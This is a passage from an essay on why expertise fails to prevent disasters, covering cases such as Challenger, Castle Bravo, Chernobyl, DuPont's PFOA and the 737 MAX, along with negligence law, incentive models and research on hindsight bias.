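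The 737 MAX crashes do not fit Perrow's theory either. A single faulty sensor could activate MCAS, and Boeing staff had raised that danger. Banking in 2008 was complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow had listed global financial markets among the new risky systems. But in his 2010 essay *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident*, he blamed people who had understood the risks and acted in their own interest. Leaded gasoline, CFCs and thalidomide did their harm over years, without a cascade of failures. The remaining cases are Three Mile Island, which Hopkins disputes, some of Sagan's close calls and perhaps the Amazon outage, none of which killed large numbers of people.

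Perrow argues that normal accidents rarely become catastrophes because several other conditions must also be met. A chemical leak kills thousands only if there is enough poison and the wind carries it to many people nearby who have had no warning. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as deadly if the other conditions had been present. This makes the small number of deaths less reassuring about how safe the plants were.

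Most of the harm therefore comes from what Perrow calls component failure accidents, which people could have prevented. He gives three reasons why they keep happening even in systems that could cause a catastrophe: there is pressure to produce more, investigators find it convenient to blame the operators, and companies can leave the public to pay for the damage.

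## By what mechanisms does expertise fail to prevent catastrophe?

The sociologist John Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that even the failure of a single part can be impossible to foresee, because engineers have to build on theories that may be wrong. He disagrees with Perrow, who thought that people could prevent any accident except a "normal accident". Researchers have found other reasons why skilled people miss or discount a danger, including knowledge scattered across an organisation and the confidence that skill produces.

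### Work beyond the tested range

Downer defines an epistemic accident as one caused by a well-founded engineering belief that proved false. His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost 35 square metres of its fuselage over Hawaii in April 1988. A flight attendant fell to her death, but the pilots landed the airplane.

Boeing designed the metal skin so that a tear would stop at the edge of a small panel, or at worst after 40 inches. To test this, it drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section. It also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the airplane's life, and found no major cracks. But that half-fuselage was new, well glued and dry. The Aloha airplane dated from 1969 and flew in salty air, and water had crept into its badly glued joints. Many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one that was too long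 for the design to stop.

Downer expects such accidents to happen mostly in new kinds of technology and to recur until somebody finds the cause. In 1954, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months of each other, because their square windows concentrated stress at the corners.

Aloha may not be the best example of an unforeseeable accident. The industry knew that some early 737s had faulty joints that cracked, and US investigators blamed the airline's maintenance. Downer answers that everyone expected the cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. He is convincing that nobody could have foreseen the cracks suddenly joining, but less convincing that nobody could have known this airplane was at risk.

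The Castle Bravo nuclear test did much more harm, though the usual explanation of what went wrong is probably mistaken. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, its designers predicted 6 to 7 megatons, and it produced 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Designers knew that neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which then fuses and releases energy. In the usual account they overlooked a similar reaction in lithium-7:

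<sup>7</sup>Li + n → <sup>4</sup>He + <sup>3</sup>H + n

Here n is a neutron and <sup>3</sup>H is tritium. Scientists had underestimated this reaction, since their figure for how readily it happens rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But they had not overlooked it entirely. A year before the test, the chemist Willard Libby told a committee of government advisers that lithium-7 also makes tritium and that somebody should measure the reaction before the government spent $150 million on a plant to supply lithium-6.

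*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports that lithium-7 adds little to Bravo's yield in modern Los Alamos computer codes. Codes at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the 1954 calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme pressure, and say the real reason for the error may never be known.

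*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), a history for the US Defense Department, attributes the harm mainly to a false theory of fallout rather than to the test's surprising yield. After Ivy Mike, a 10-megaton test in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5 percent of the radioactive debris and concluded that the rest had probably stayed in the stratosphere. The Bravo planners therefore assumed that dangerous fallout would come only from a column 15 miles wide below the stratosphere. They added safety margins, such as counting 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, but the top of the cloud spread to about 100 miles across and dropped heavy particles within hours. The fallout overexposed some 665 islanders, including people on Rongelap Atoll, more than 100 miles away.

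Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud almost as high. Eleven days before the test, Bravo's designers had named 15 megatons as the possible maximum. Kunkle worked for Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and Ristvet for a defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the planners, but they quote the original messages.

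The planners' belief about fallout was reasonable, but they relied on it too heavily. Their belief rested largely on one comparable test, and a scientist who had watched the Mike cloud had reported possible fallout from its top. The planners evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll before Mike because they did not know what to expect, but they did not evacuate Rongelap before Bravo.

### Knowledge that nobody combines

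The sociologist Barry Turner read official inquiry reports on 84 accidents and disasters in Britain. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared three of these cases in detail. In each, organisations held rigid beliefs about what could go wrong, worried about a different danger, and dismissed complaints from outsiders. Turner used the term "incubation period" for the years when such warnings pile up unnoticed.

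One of his three cases is the collision at Hixon in Staffordshire in January 1968, when an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over a railway crossing, killing 11 people. The crossing was a new automatic type that gave road users 24 seconds' warning. The transporter was 148 feet long and moving at about 2 miles per hour, so it needed nearly a minute to clear the tracks. Railway engineers knew the warning time and the haulage company knew the size and speed of its vehicle, but nobody combined these facts. A notice told drivers of slow vehicles to telephone the signalman first, but neither the crew nor their police escort did so. The company had written to the railway after a near miss at another automatic crossing and received a dismissive reply.

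Tombs (1990) applied Turner's ideas to Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where an explosion and fire killed 167 people in 1988. The night crew had started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. Tombs adds that hierarchy distorts what people tell each other, so better record-keeping may not be enough.

The inquiries took testimony from everyone involved, so they are good evidence about how disasters develop. They reveal little about how often scattered knowledge leads to disaster, because every large organisation has facts that nobody has combined, and Turner studied only cases that ended in disaster.

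### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people gradually come to treat a warning sign as routine because nothing bad has followed from it. They compare each new anomaly with the last one they accepted instead of with the original standard.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. Under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, found in tests that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, and they judged the damage acceptable. When the damage recurred, they compared it with this new limit. In 1985 one ring failed to seal at all, and NASA formally restricted further launches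 until the problem was solved. A manager then waived the restriction before every flight.

Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to the schedule. After reading more than 100,000 pages of records, she concluded that the managers and engineers had followed the rules. They analysed and documented each anomaly and took it through the required reviews, and NASA's procedures permitted the waivers.

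On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, freezing weather was forecast. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA's managers asked for data, and the engineers' case looked weak because gas had also leaked past one of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Nobody at the meeting compared temperature with O-ring damage across all the flights, including those with no damage. All four launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones.

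The 24 successful flights were much weaker evidence than they seemed. If each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed about 38 percent of the time.

Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the final evening. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the joints could cause a catastrophe, so he had not come to see the damage as normal. That evening, the engineers also had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. Downer objects more generally that working technology always has many irregularities, and that some of them look like warnings only in hindsight. That is often true, but here NASA's design standard allowed no damage.

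Columbia is the best evidence that Challenger was no fluke. The shuttle broke up on re-entry in 2003 because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. In *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales*, Shields attributes both losses to small decisions that each seemed routine. NASA made the decisions that led to the loss of Columbia after a public inquiry into the loss of Challenger.

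### Overconfidence

Physicists report each measurement with a margin of error, and later measurements show whether the margin was wide enough. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked 27 measurements of the speed of light made between 1875 and 1958. If the margins had been right, the true value would have fallen outside the 98 percent range for about 2 percent of the measurements, but it did so for about 11 percent. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so his error was four times the margin he stated.

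The likely reason is that people estimate their error from the sources they know about. If an overlooked source is as large as all the known ones together, the true spread is √2 times the stated one, and with normally distributed errors about 10 percent of results fall outside the stated 98 percent range. That is close to what Henrion and Fischhoff found in the work of careful people whose rivals would check it.

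For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts in politics and economics over some twenty years. Events they called impossible happened about 15 percent of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about 25 percent of the time. The experts did better than students but no better than well-read amateurs, and simple statistical rules beat them. Tetlock chose questions with uncertain answers, so his experts probably do better on everyday matters in their fields.

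After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, asked people at NASA how likely they thought the loss of a shuttle was. Working engineers said about 1 in 100. Managers said 1 in 100,000, a rate at which NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. The programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, close to the engineers' estimate, so expertise does not inevitably lead to overconfidence.

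### Missing or late feedback

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in expert judgement, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition saved lives. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they concluded that both were right about different kinds of work. Expert intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence does not show whether these conditions hold.

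Weather forecasters can learn from their errors because they find out the next day whether it rained. When American forecasters say there is a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. In a 1981 study, when doctors put a patient's chance of pneumonia at nearly 90 percent, X-rays confirmed it in only about 20 percent of cases. A doctor who treats a cough as pneumonia and sees the patient recover learns little about whether the diagnosis was right.

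The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows how a lack of feedback can mislead engineers as well. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. Kroll and colleagues cite it as a case of overconfidence in a design. The manufacturer had some grounds for confidence, because much of the software came from an older machine with no record of overdoses. The older machine had the same fault, but it also had physical safety locks that kept it from harming anyone, and the new machine lacked them. Operators saw only an unexplained error code, the injuries took time to develop, and the manufacturer told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. The cause emerged after two overdoses within three weeks at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, when the operator who had run the machine both times reproduced the fault with the hospital's physicist.

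Experts can sometimes make up for poor feedback. Molina and Rowland predicted ozone loss by calculation before anyone observed it, and the heart-rhythm trial provided the comparison that doctors lacked.

### Skill that invites riskier tasks

People who feel safer may take more risks, an effect researchers call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved drivers but made them less careful, so more pedestrians died and total deaths did not fall. Later research mostly contradicts him. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states before and after they required seat belts. They found that belts saved lives, but found no significant sign that drivers endangered others more.

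The evidence of compensation is better when people gain control and not just protection. In Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard, had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers took more risks. A Norwegian evaluation in 1988 found that a compulsory course on driving on slippery roads increased accidents among young men, probably by making them more confident. Another study found that American racing drivers had more crashes and speeding offences on ordinary roads than comparable drivers, though people who like speed may be more likely to take up racing.

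Skilled organisations can also take on harder tasks, where an accident does more damage. A crew that halves its chance of an accident but takes on work where an accident would do five times the damage multiplies the expected harm by 2.5. In 2009 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon completed one of the deepest oil wells ever drilled. On 20 April 2010 it was finishing a well under 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. Managers were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. The rig exploded that night, killing 11 people.

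After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, oil flowed for 87 days because methods for stopping leaks in shallow water failed at the well's depth. Limited expertise was only part of the cause. The national commission that investigated blamed poor management, and high oil prices gave companies ample reason to drill in deep water.

### Which mechanisms operated where

The table matches the mechanisms to the disasters. The last column lists cases where a mechanism played a smaller part or where the evidence is weaker.

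| Mechanism | Clearest cases | Less clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Work beyond the tested range | Castle Bravo, CFCs, Aloha flight 243 | Chernobyl, Challenger, the 2008 crisis |
| Knowledge that nobody combined | Chernobyl, 737 MAX, Hixon, Piper Alpha | Three Mile Island, the 2008 crisis |
| Normalization of deviance | Challenger, Columbia | Chernobyl |
| Overconfidence | The 2008 crisis, cane toads | 737 MAX, Castle Bravo, Therac-25 |
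| Missing or late feedback | Leaded gasoline, CFCs, DES, heart-rhythm drugs | Vioxx, Therac-25, the 2008 crisis |
| Skill that invites riskier tasks | Deepwater Horizon | The 2008 crisis |

The psychologist James Reason argued that recent disasters in high-risk technologies had many causes, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". Chernobyl fits this description well, because low-power running that nobody had studied, scattered knowledge and tolerance of the control rods' flaw all contributed. Correcting any one of these might have prevented the explosion.

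The Challenger disaster required both a habit of accepting damaged O-rings and a launch in far colder weather than any before it. At Boeing, scattered knowledge about the 737 MAX was dangerous because the company was also too confident that pilots would react within seconds. In 2008, banks were too confident in credit ratings that had not yet been tested by a nationwide housing slump.

The heart-rhythm drugs needed little more than poor feedback. None of the six mechanisms explains China's sparrow campaign, in which Mao overruled the biologists.

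## Were these disasters honest errors or indifference to harm?

Mao went ahead with the sparrow campaign against biologists' advice, whereas nobody in 1928 could have warned Thomas Midgley that his refrigerant would damage the ozone layer. Neither man wanted the harm, so both disasters count as accidents, but only Midgley lacked the relevant information. People who cause a disaster can be in any of four positions:

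- The risk was unknowable, because nobody yet had the theory or the instruments to detect it.
- The risk was unexamined. Somebody could have found it, but nobody looked.
- They knew of the risk and accepted it.
- They knew of the risk and hid it from the people in danger or from those who could have stopped them.

These positions describe people, so colleagues in one organisation can be in different ones.

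### Negligence and recklessness

Lawyers draw similar lines. The *Model Penal Code* is a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under it, a person is negligent if he fails to notice a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" that he should have noticed, and reckless if he consciously disregards one. Either way, his conduct must fall far below the standard of a reasonable or law-abiding person. So failing to look for a risk is at worst negligent, and nobody is at fault for missing a risk he could not have known about. Hiding a risk can also be fraud, which is why prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government.

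Accepting a known risk is not always reckless. The *Commentary on §702-206*, the official notes to a section of Hawaii's penal code, gives the example of a surgeon, who may knowingly create a substantial risk for a proper purpose. The Soviet planners who let the Aral Sea shrink thought they had a proper purpose too.

In civil cases, where victims sue for compensation, the line is less clear. Rapp (2008), in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, explains that the usual American definition of recklessness covers both people who act despite a risk they recognise and people who know facts that would alert a reasonable person to the risk but do not draw the conclusion themselves. By that definition, a reactor designer who had seen the measurements of both the steam effect and the control rods could be reckless without having imagined the explosion.

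### When a precaution is worth its cost

Judging whether a risk was justifiable means comparing it with something, and the best-known comparison comes from Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak.

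Hand, a federal appeals judge, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P of an accident, the loss L it would cause, and the burden B of preventing it. The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

Hand held, without assigning any figures, that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. He left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

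Suppose a chemical plant has a 2 percent chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, and a $50 million safety system would remove the risk. The expected damage is $200 million, so the company should buy the system.

Whether a precaution seems worth its cost depends on the estimated probability of disaster. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given launch at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. For every $1 billion that a loss would cost, the engineers' estimate would justify spending up to $10 million per launch on prevention, and the managers' only $10,000. A manager who sincerely believes the lower estimate can refuse almost any precaution and still think he is being careful.

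### Why an informed company might still gamble

Hand's formula counts the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A company that bears only a share s of the loss, and cares about nothing else, buys the precaution only if

B < s × P × L

If the chemical company would bear 5 percent of the damage, its expected loss is 0.05 × 0.02 × $10 billion, or $10 million. Not buying the safety system saves the company $40 million on average and costs everyone else $190 million. The company has calculated correctly and knows exactly how dangerous the plant is.

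Better information would rarely change the company's decision. The system is worth buying for society if the chance of an accident is above 0.5 percent (B/L), but the company buys it only if the chance is above 10 percent (B/sL). If the chance is between those two figures, the company would decline even if it knew the exact probability.

One reason for a low s is that nobody can lose more than they own. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 as if it cost $30,000. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company cannot lose more than $100 million.

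Delay and the chance of escaping punishment lower s further. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines DuPont's internal documents on PFOA, a toxic chemical the company used to make Teflon and released into the air, ground and drinking water from 1951 to 2013. By 1984 people at DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and accumulated in human blood, and that year they learned that it had reached local water supplies. Executives met to consider giving up PFOA or cutting emissions, but they did neither and doubled production.

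DuPont started paying large penalties in 2017. Shapira and Zingales calculate that a $1 billion penalty that year was equivalent to $100 million in 1984, at a discount rate of about 7 percent a year. They conclude that even if DuPont had foreseen that penalty, polluting could still have been more profitable as long as executives thought the chance of being caught and punished was below 19 percent. A 19 percent chance of a $100 million penalty has an expected cost of $19 million, less than 2 percent of the eventual $1 billion.

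The DuPont documents make ignorance an unlikely explanation, because insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". They don't show how likely the executives thought it was that DuPont would be held to account. Shapira and Zingales argue that it took several unlikely events for that to happen, so the executives probably thought the odds were low. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because a rich company with a good reputation should have been among the least likely to pollute knowingly, but one case is weak evidence of how often companies do so.

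The model also leaves out conscience. Decision-makers who care about strangers consider more than their own financial losses, and many executives would refuse a profitable gamble with other people's lives. But the model can apply to any company that judges decisions by their effect on its accounts, even if no one there is malicious.

### Which disasters fit which position

The table classifies the main cases. "Disputed" means that the evidence supports more than one position.

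| Case | Position | Main evidence | Doubt or division |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs before 1974 | Unknowable | Molina and Rowland first described the danger in 1974 | Manufacturers later called the danger unproven and kept selling |
| Castle Bravo's fallout | Unexamined | The planners' messages, in Kunkle and Ristvet's history | The planners had a reasonable theory, but it rested largely on one test |
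| Thalidomide and birth defects | Unexamined | Grünenthal's leaflets recommended the drug in pregnancy without tests on pregnant women | Grünenthal says its testing met the standards of the time |
| DES | Unexamined | The 1978 reanalysis found harm in data from the 1953 trial | Doctors could already have known that the drug did not work |
| Heart-rhythm drugs | Unexamined | CAST made the comparison with a placebo that revealed the deaths | Doctors had plausible reasons to expect a benefit |
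| Cane toads | Unexamined | The National Museum of Australia's account of the missing studies | Froggatt had warned that the toad could become a pest |
| CDO ratings | Disputed | Foote and colleagues' evidence that insiders believed in the market | Emails show that some bankers thought the products were rubbish |
| Leaded gasoline, harm to the public | Disputed | The 1926 committee asked for research that nobody did | Several scientists had warned of the danger, and the industry paid for most of the research |
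| Vioxx, 2000–2004 | Disputed | The VIGOR trial's heart attacks | Merck credited naproxen with preventing them |
| Chernobyl | Accepted by designers | The Soviet regulator's 1991 report | The operators did not know, and the designers had not calculated the consequences |
| 737 MAX | Accepted by some, hidden by others | The House staff's report and Boeing's 2021 admission | The chief project engineer did not know, and a jury acquitted the one person tried |
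| Challenger | Accepted | NASA's waivers before each flight | Vaughan thinks the engineers honestly judged the damage to be safe |
| Aral Sea | Accepted | Micklin's Soviet sources | The planners expected the sea to shrink but not the salt storms |
| Sparrows | Accepted | Zhu Xi's warning | Mao may not have believed it |
| PFOA after 1984 | Accepted | DuPont's internal documents | The executives' own estimate of the odds is unknown |

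Concealment is the hardest to prove, because it requires evidence of what someone knew and what they meant others to believe. It also usually concerns one fact, not the whole disaster. Boeing's admitted deception about MCAS, for example, doesn't show that its pilots expected a crash. Soviet officials concealed the cause of the 1975 Leningrad accident from the managers of similar plants, but the designers may have thought a catastrophe impossible.

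Scholars disagree most about Challenger and leaded gasoline. NASA's years of waivers look more like an honest error than the decision made the evening before launch. Robert Kehoe may have sincerely believed that lead was harmless below his threshold. Kovarik's evidence that the companies denied having alternatives suggests they were dishonest about those alternatives, but not that Kehoe misrepresented what he thought lead did to children.

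### When it pays not to look

Kehoe's laboratory is hard to classify because the companies that sold lead paid for its work and so decided which questions got answers. The economist's model explains why such companies may prefer not to know. Suppose the chemical company doesn't know whether its plant has the dangerous fault. There is a 1 in 10 chance that it does, and a $1 million study would settle the question. The study is worth $15 million to society, because there is a 1 in 10 chance that it would lead to a net saving of $150 million. It is worth nothing to the company, which would not buy the safety system even if the study found the fault.

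Laws can strengthen the incentive not to investigate risks. Shapira and Zingales describe how the American chemicals law of 1976 exempted substances already in use, including PFOA, and relied on manufacturers to report damaging findings about them. A manufacturer with a very profitable chemical therefore had a reason not to test it. Rapp notes that American courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for recklessness but rarely for carelessness. The higher penalty discourages people from ignoring risks they know about, but it also gives them a reason not to learn about risks.

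The Model Penal Code partly closes this loophole. When an offence requires knowledge of a fact, someone aware of a high probability that the fact is true counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it is false. The exception protects honest mistakes, but it also protects people who have talked themselves into a convenient belief. Rapp thinks the distinction between conscious and unconscious disregard is itself shaky, because research on judgement finds that people are over-optimistic, deceive themselves and make many choices without deliberating.

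The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, in 2023 shows how hard it can be to tell honest error from indifference. Kroll and colleagues recount that the bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that a rise in interest rates would badly damage the bank's bond holdings, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The staff who changed the model may have thought the new assumptions were more realistic, or they may have wanted a better result, and they may not have known which.

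### Did people usually know?

Kroll and colleagues claim that people knew the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Challenger beforehand and failed to act. In six of the 15 cases in the table, somebody in the responsible organisation or government clearly knew of the main hazard: Chernobyl, the 737 MAX, Challenger, the Aral Sea, the sparrow campaign and PFOA. Whether anyone there knew is disputed in three more. In the other six, including CFCs and most of the medicines, nobody had identified the harm beforehand, although Froggatt had given a general warning about cane toads.

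The claim therefore holds better for failures of complicated machines, which are mostly what Kroll and colleagues discuss, than for new products. Even with machines, whether it holds depends on whose knowledge counts. At Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer had described the danger in memos, but the operators had never heard of it. Kroll and colleagues' own paper gives evidence against a strong reading of the claim, since they write that designers who had foreseen a system's failure would probably have redesigned it, and that the night shift at Chernobyl did not recognise the hazardous state of the reactor.

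In most of the engineering disasters, somebody knew of an important hazard, but the response was too weak. Sometimes people did act, as when Chernobyl's designers changed the fuel and the FAA sent pilots a directive.

### What more knowledge would have changed

When nobody had examined a danger, finding it often ended the harm quickly, as with the heart-rhythm drugs and thalidomide. But more knowledge may change nothing when people have already accepted the danger. DuPont increased production of Teflon after it learned that PFOA was in drinking water, yet it agreed to give up CFCs once it expected to profit from the substitutes. The company had plenty of scientific expertise in both cases, but its interests no longer depended on continuing the harm from CFCs.

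A more capable decision-maker, human or machine, would estimate P more accurately, but would still skip the chemical plant's safety system if it cared only about its own 5 percent of the loss. Changing that decision requires raising s, the share of the loss it bears. Liability insurance can do this, because an insurer that can observe precautions will charge dangerous plants more. But as Shavell shows, people who own little have less reason to buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 loss spends seven-tenths of the premium on damage he would never have had to pay for, so governments may need to make insurance compulsory.

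Heavier penalties also raise s, but Shapira and Zingales warn that they may make companies more eager to suppress evidence. They would rather make discovery more likely, for example by allowing private citizens to sue polluters on the government's behalf (qui tam). That would help most where somebody inside the company already knows about the harm, and much less where the company has avoided testing the chemical, because its employees would have nothing to reveal.

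## Does hindsight make the experts look worse than they were?

Congressional staff searched some 600,000 pages of records about the 737 MAX, already knowing that MCAS had brought down two airplanes. An engineer's question about a single sensor, which seemed minor in 2015, was bound to stand out in 2020. Nearly everyone who has judged Chernobyl, Challenger or thalidomide also knew the outcome. Psychologists have studied two ways this knowledge distorts judgement. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out.

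### Experiments on known outcomes

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a medical journal's reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the basic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so most of these students were misinformed.

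In one version, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance, and students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. In all 24 such comparisons across the stories, reporting an outcome raised the probability students gave it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reporting an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

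Learning from an outcome can be reasonable, since a reactor explosion shows that the reactor could explode. So Fischhoff also told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The average shift was still 9.2 points, and it was 8.7 points when he asked them to guess how other students had answered without knowing the outcome.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), twenty students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. They knew the risk was 8 percent in both versions, so they had no reason to judge the decision differently.

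In a later experiment, the students read that other staff performed the operation and that the physician knew no more than the students did. They still rated physicians as less competent after bad outcomes, but only by about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

Specialists judging their own field show a larger effect. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 real cases in which a patient had been injured. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent one became temporary. Disaster investigators are in a similar position, except that the harm they know about is much worse.

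In a 1995 mock-jury study, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter as a precaution against floods. They told a second group that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. Given the figures in the case, the precaution was worth its cost if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent. In the first group, 24 percent wanted the precaution, but 57 percent of the second group found the city negligent.

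*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (2016) argues that an Italian court made this mistake in 2012, when it sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison over an earthquake at L'Aquila that killed about 300 people. The case is less clear than that, because prosecutors accused the group of falsely reassuring residents, not of failing to predict the earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence.

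### How strong are the biases?

Researchers usually report the size of such effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than do about 65 percent of people who don't know it.

Two meta-analyses found that hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35, and found that the effect depended on how familiar people were with the task. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found a d of 0.39. Pooled estimates like these tend to be too high because journals publish positive findings more readily.

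Recent replications, in which researchers registered their plans before collecting data, have had conflicting results on hindsight bias. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome and found a larger effect than the reviews did. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it in Brazil and found no significant effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a second failed replication, from 2024, but that study and the Brazilian one both looked at symptoms of depression, so they may be the same project.

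The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. It found a large effect, even among the 44 who said outcomes should not count (d = 0.64).

| Study | Bias | Evidence | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | Hindsight | 122 studies | about 0.35 |
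| Guilbault and colleagues | Hindsight | 95 studies | 0.39 |
| Chen and colleagues | Hindsight | 890 people | 0.60 |
| Seda and colleagues | Hindsight | 431 people | 0.12 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician decides | Outcome | 345 people | 1.10 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient decides | Outcome | 347 people | 0.77 |

The large estimates of outcome bias come from a single story about surgery, so they may not apply to reactors or banks. Hindsight can also make events seem less predictable. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people thought events were less foreseeable and less inevitable after they had happened than before, although they remembered their own predictions as closer to what happened than they had been.

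In the 1975 experiments, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it, so a 1 percent risk would look like a 2 percent risk. If hindsight bias is about that strong in real inquiries, it can make a borderline decision look negligent, as in the drawbridge case, but it cannot make an unforeseeable disaster look obvious. Nobody has measured how strong the bias is after a real catastrophe, when people are grieving and looking for someone to blame.

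### What reduces them

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on the subject, reports that the bias persisted in a 1977 experiment even after people had learned about it and tried to avoid it. Kamin and Rachlinski also gave some of their jurors an instruction about hindsight, with no clear benefit.

Making people think about what else could have happened reduces hindsight bias more. In 1988 Hal Arkes and his colleagues asked neuropsychologists to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right, and this greatly reduced the bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the result first estimated how likely it had been, then estimated again as if they did not know it. Their average estimate fell from 58.85 to 49.22 percent. Some of them may have lowered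 their estimates only because they guessed that the researchers wanted this.

As a remedy for outcome bias, Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people judged decisions more fairly after considering what the decision-maker had intended. The safest remedy is to hide the outcome from the person judging, but that is hard to do for a disaster as famous as Chernobyl.

### A test that uses only earlier documents

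A fair test of the experts in a disaster would imitate the group in the 1975 experiments that did not know the outcome:

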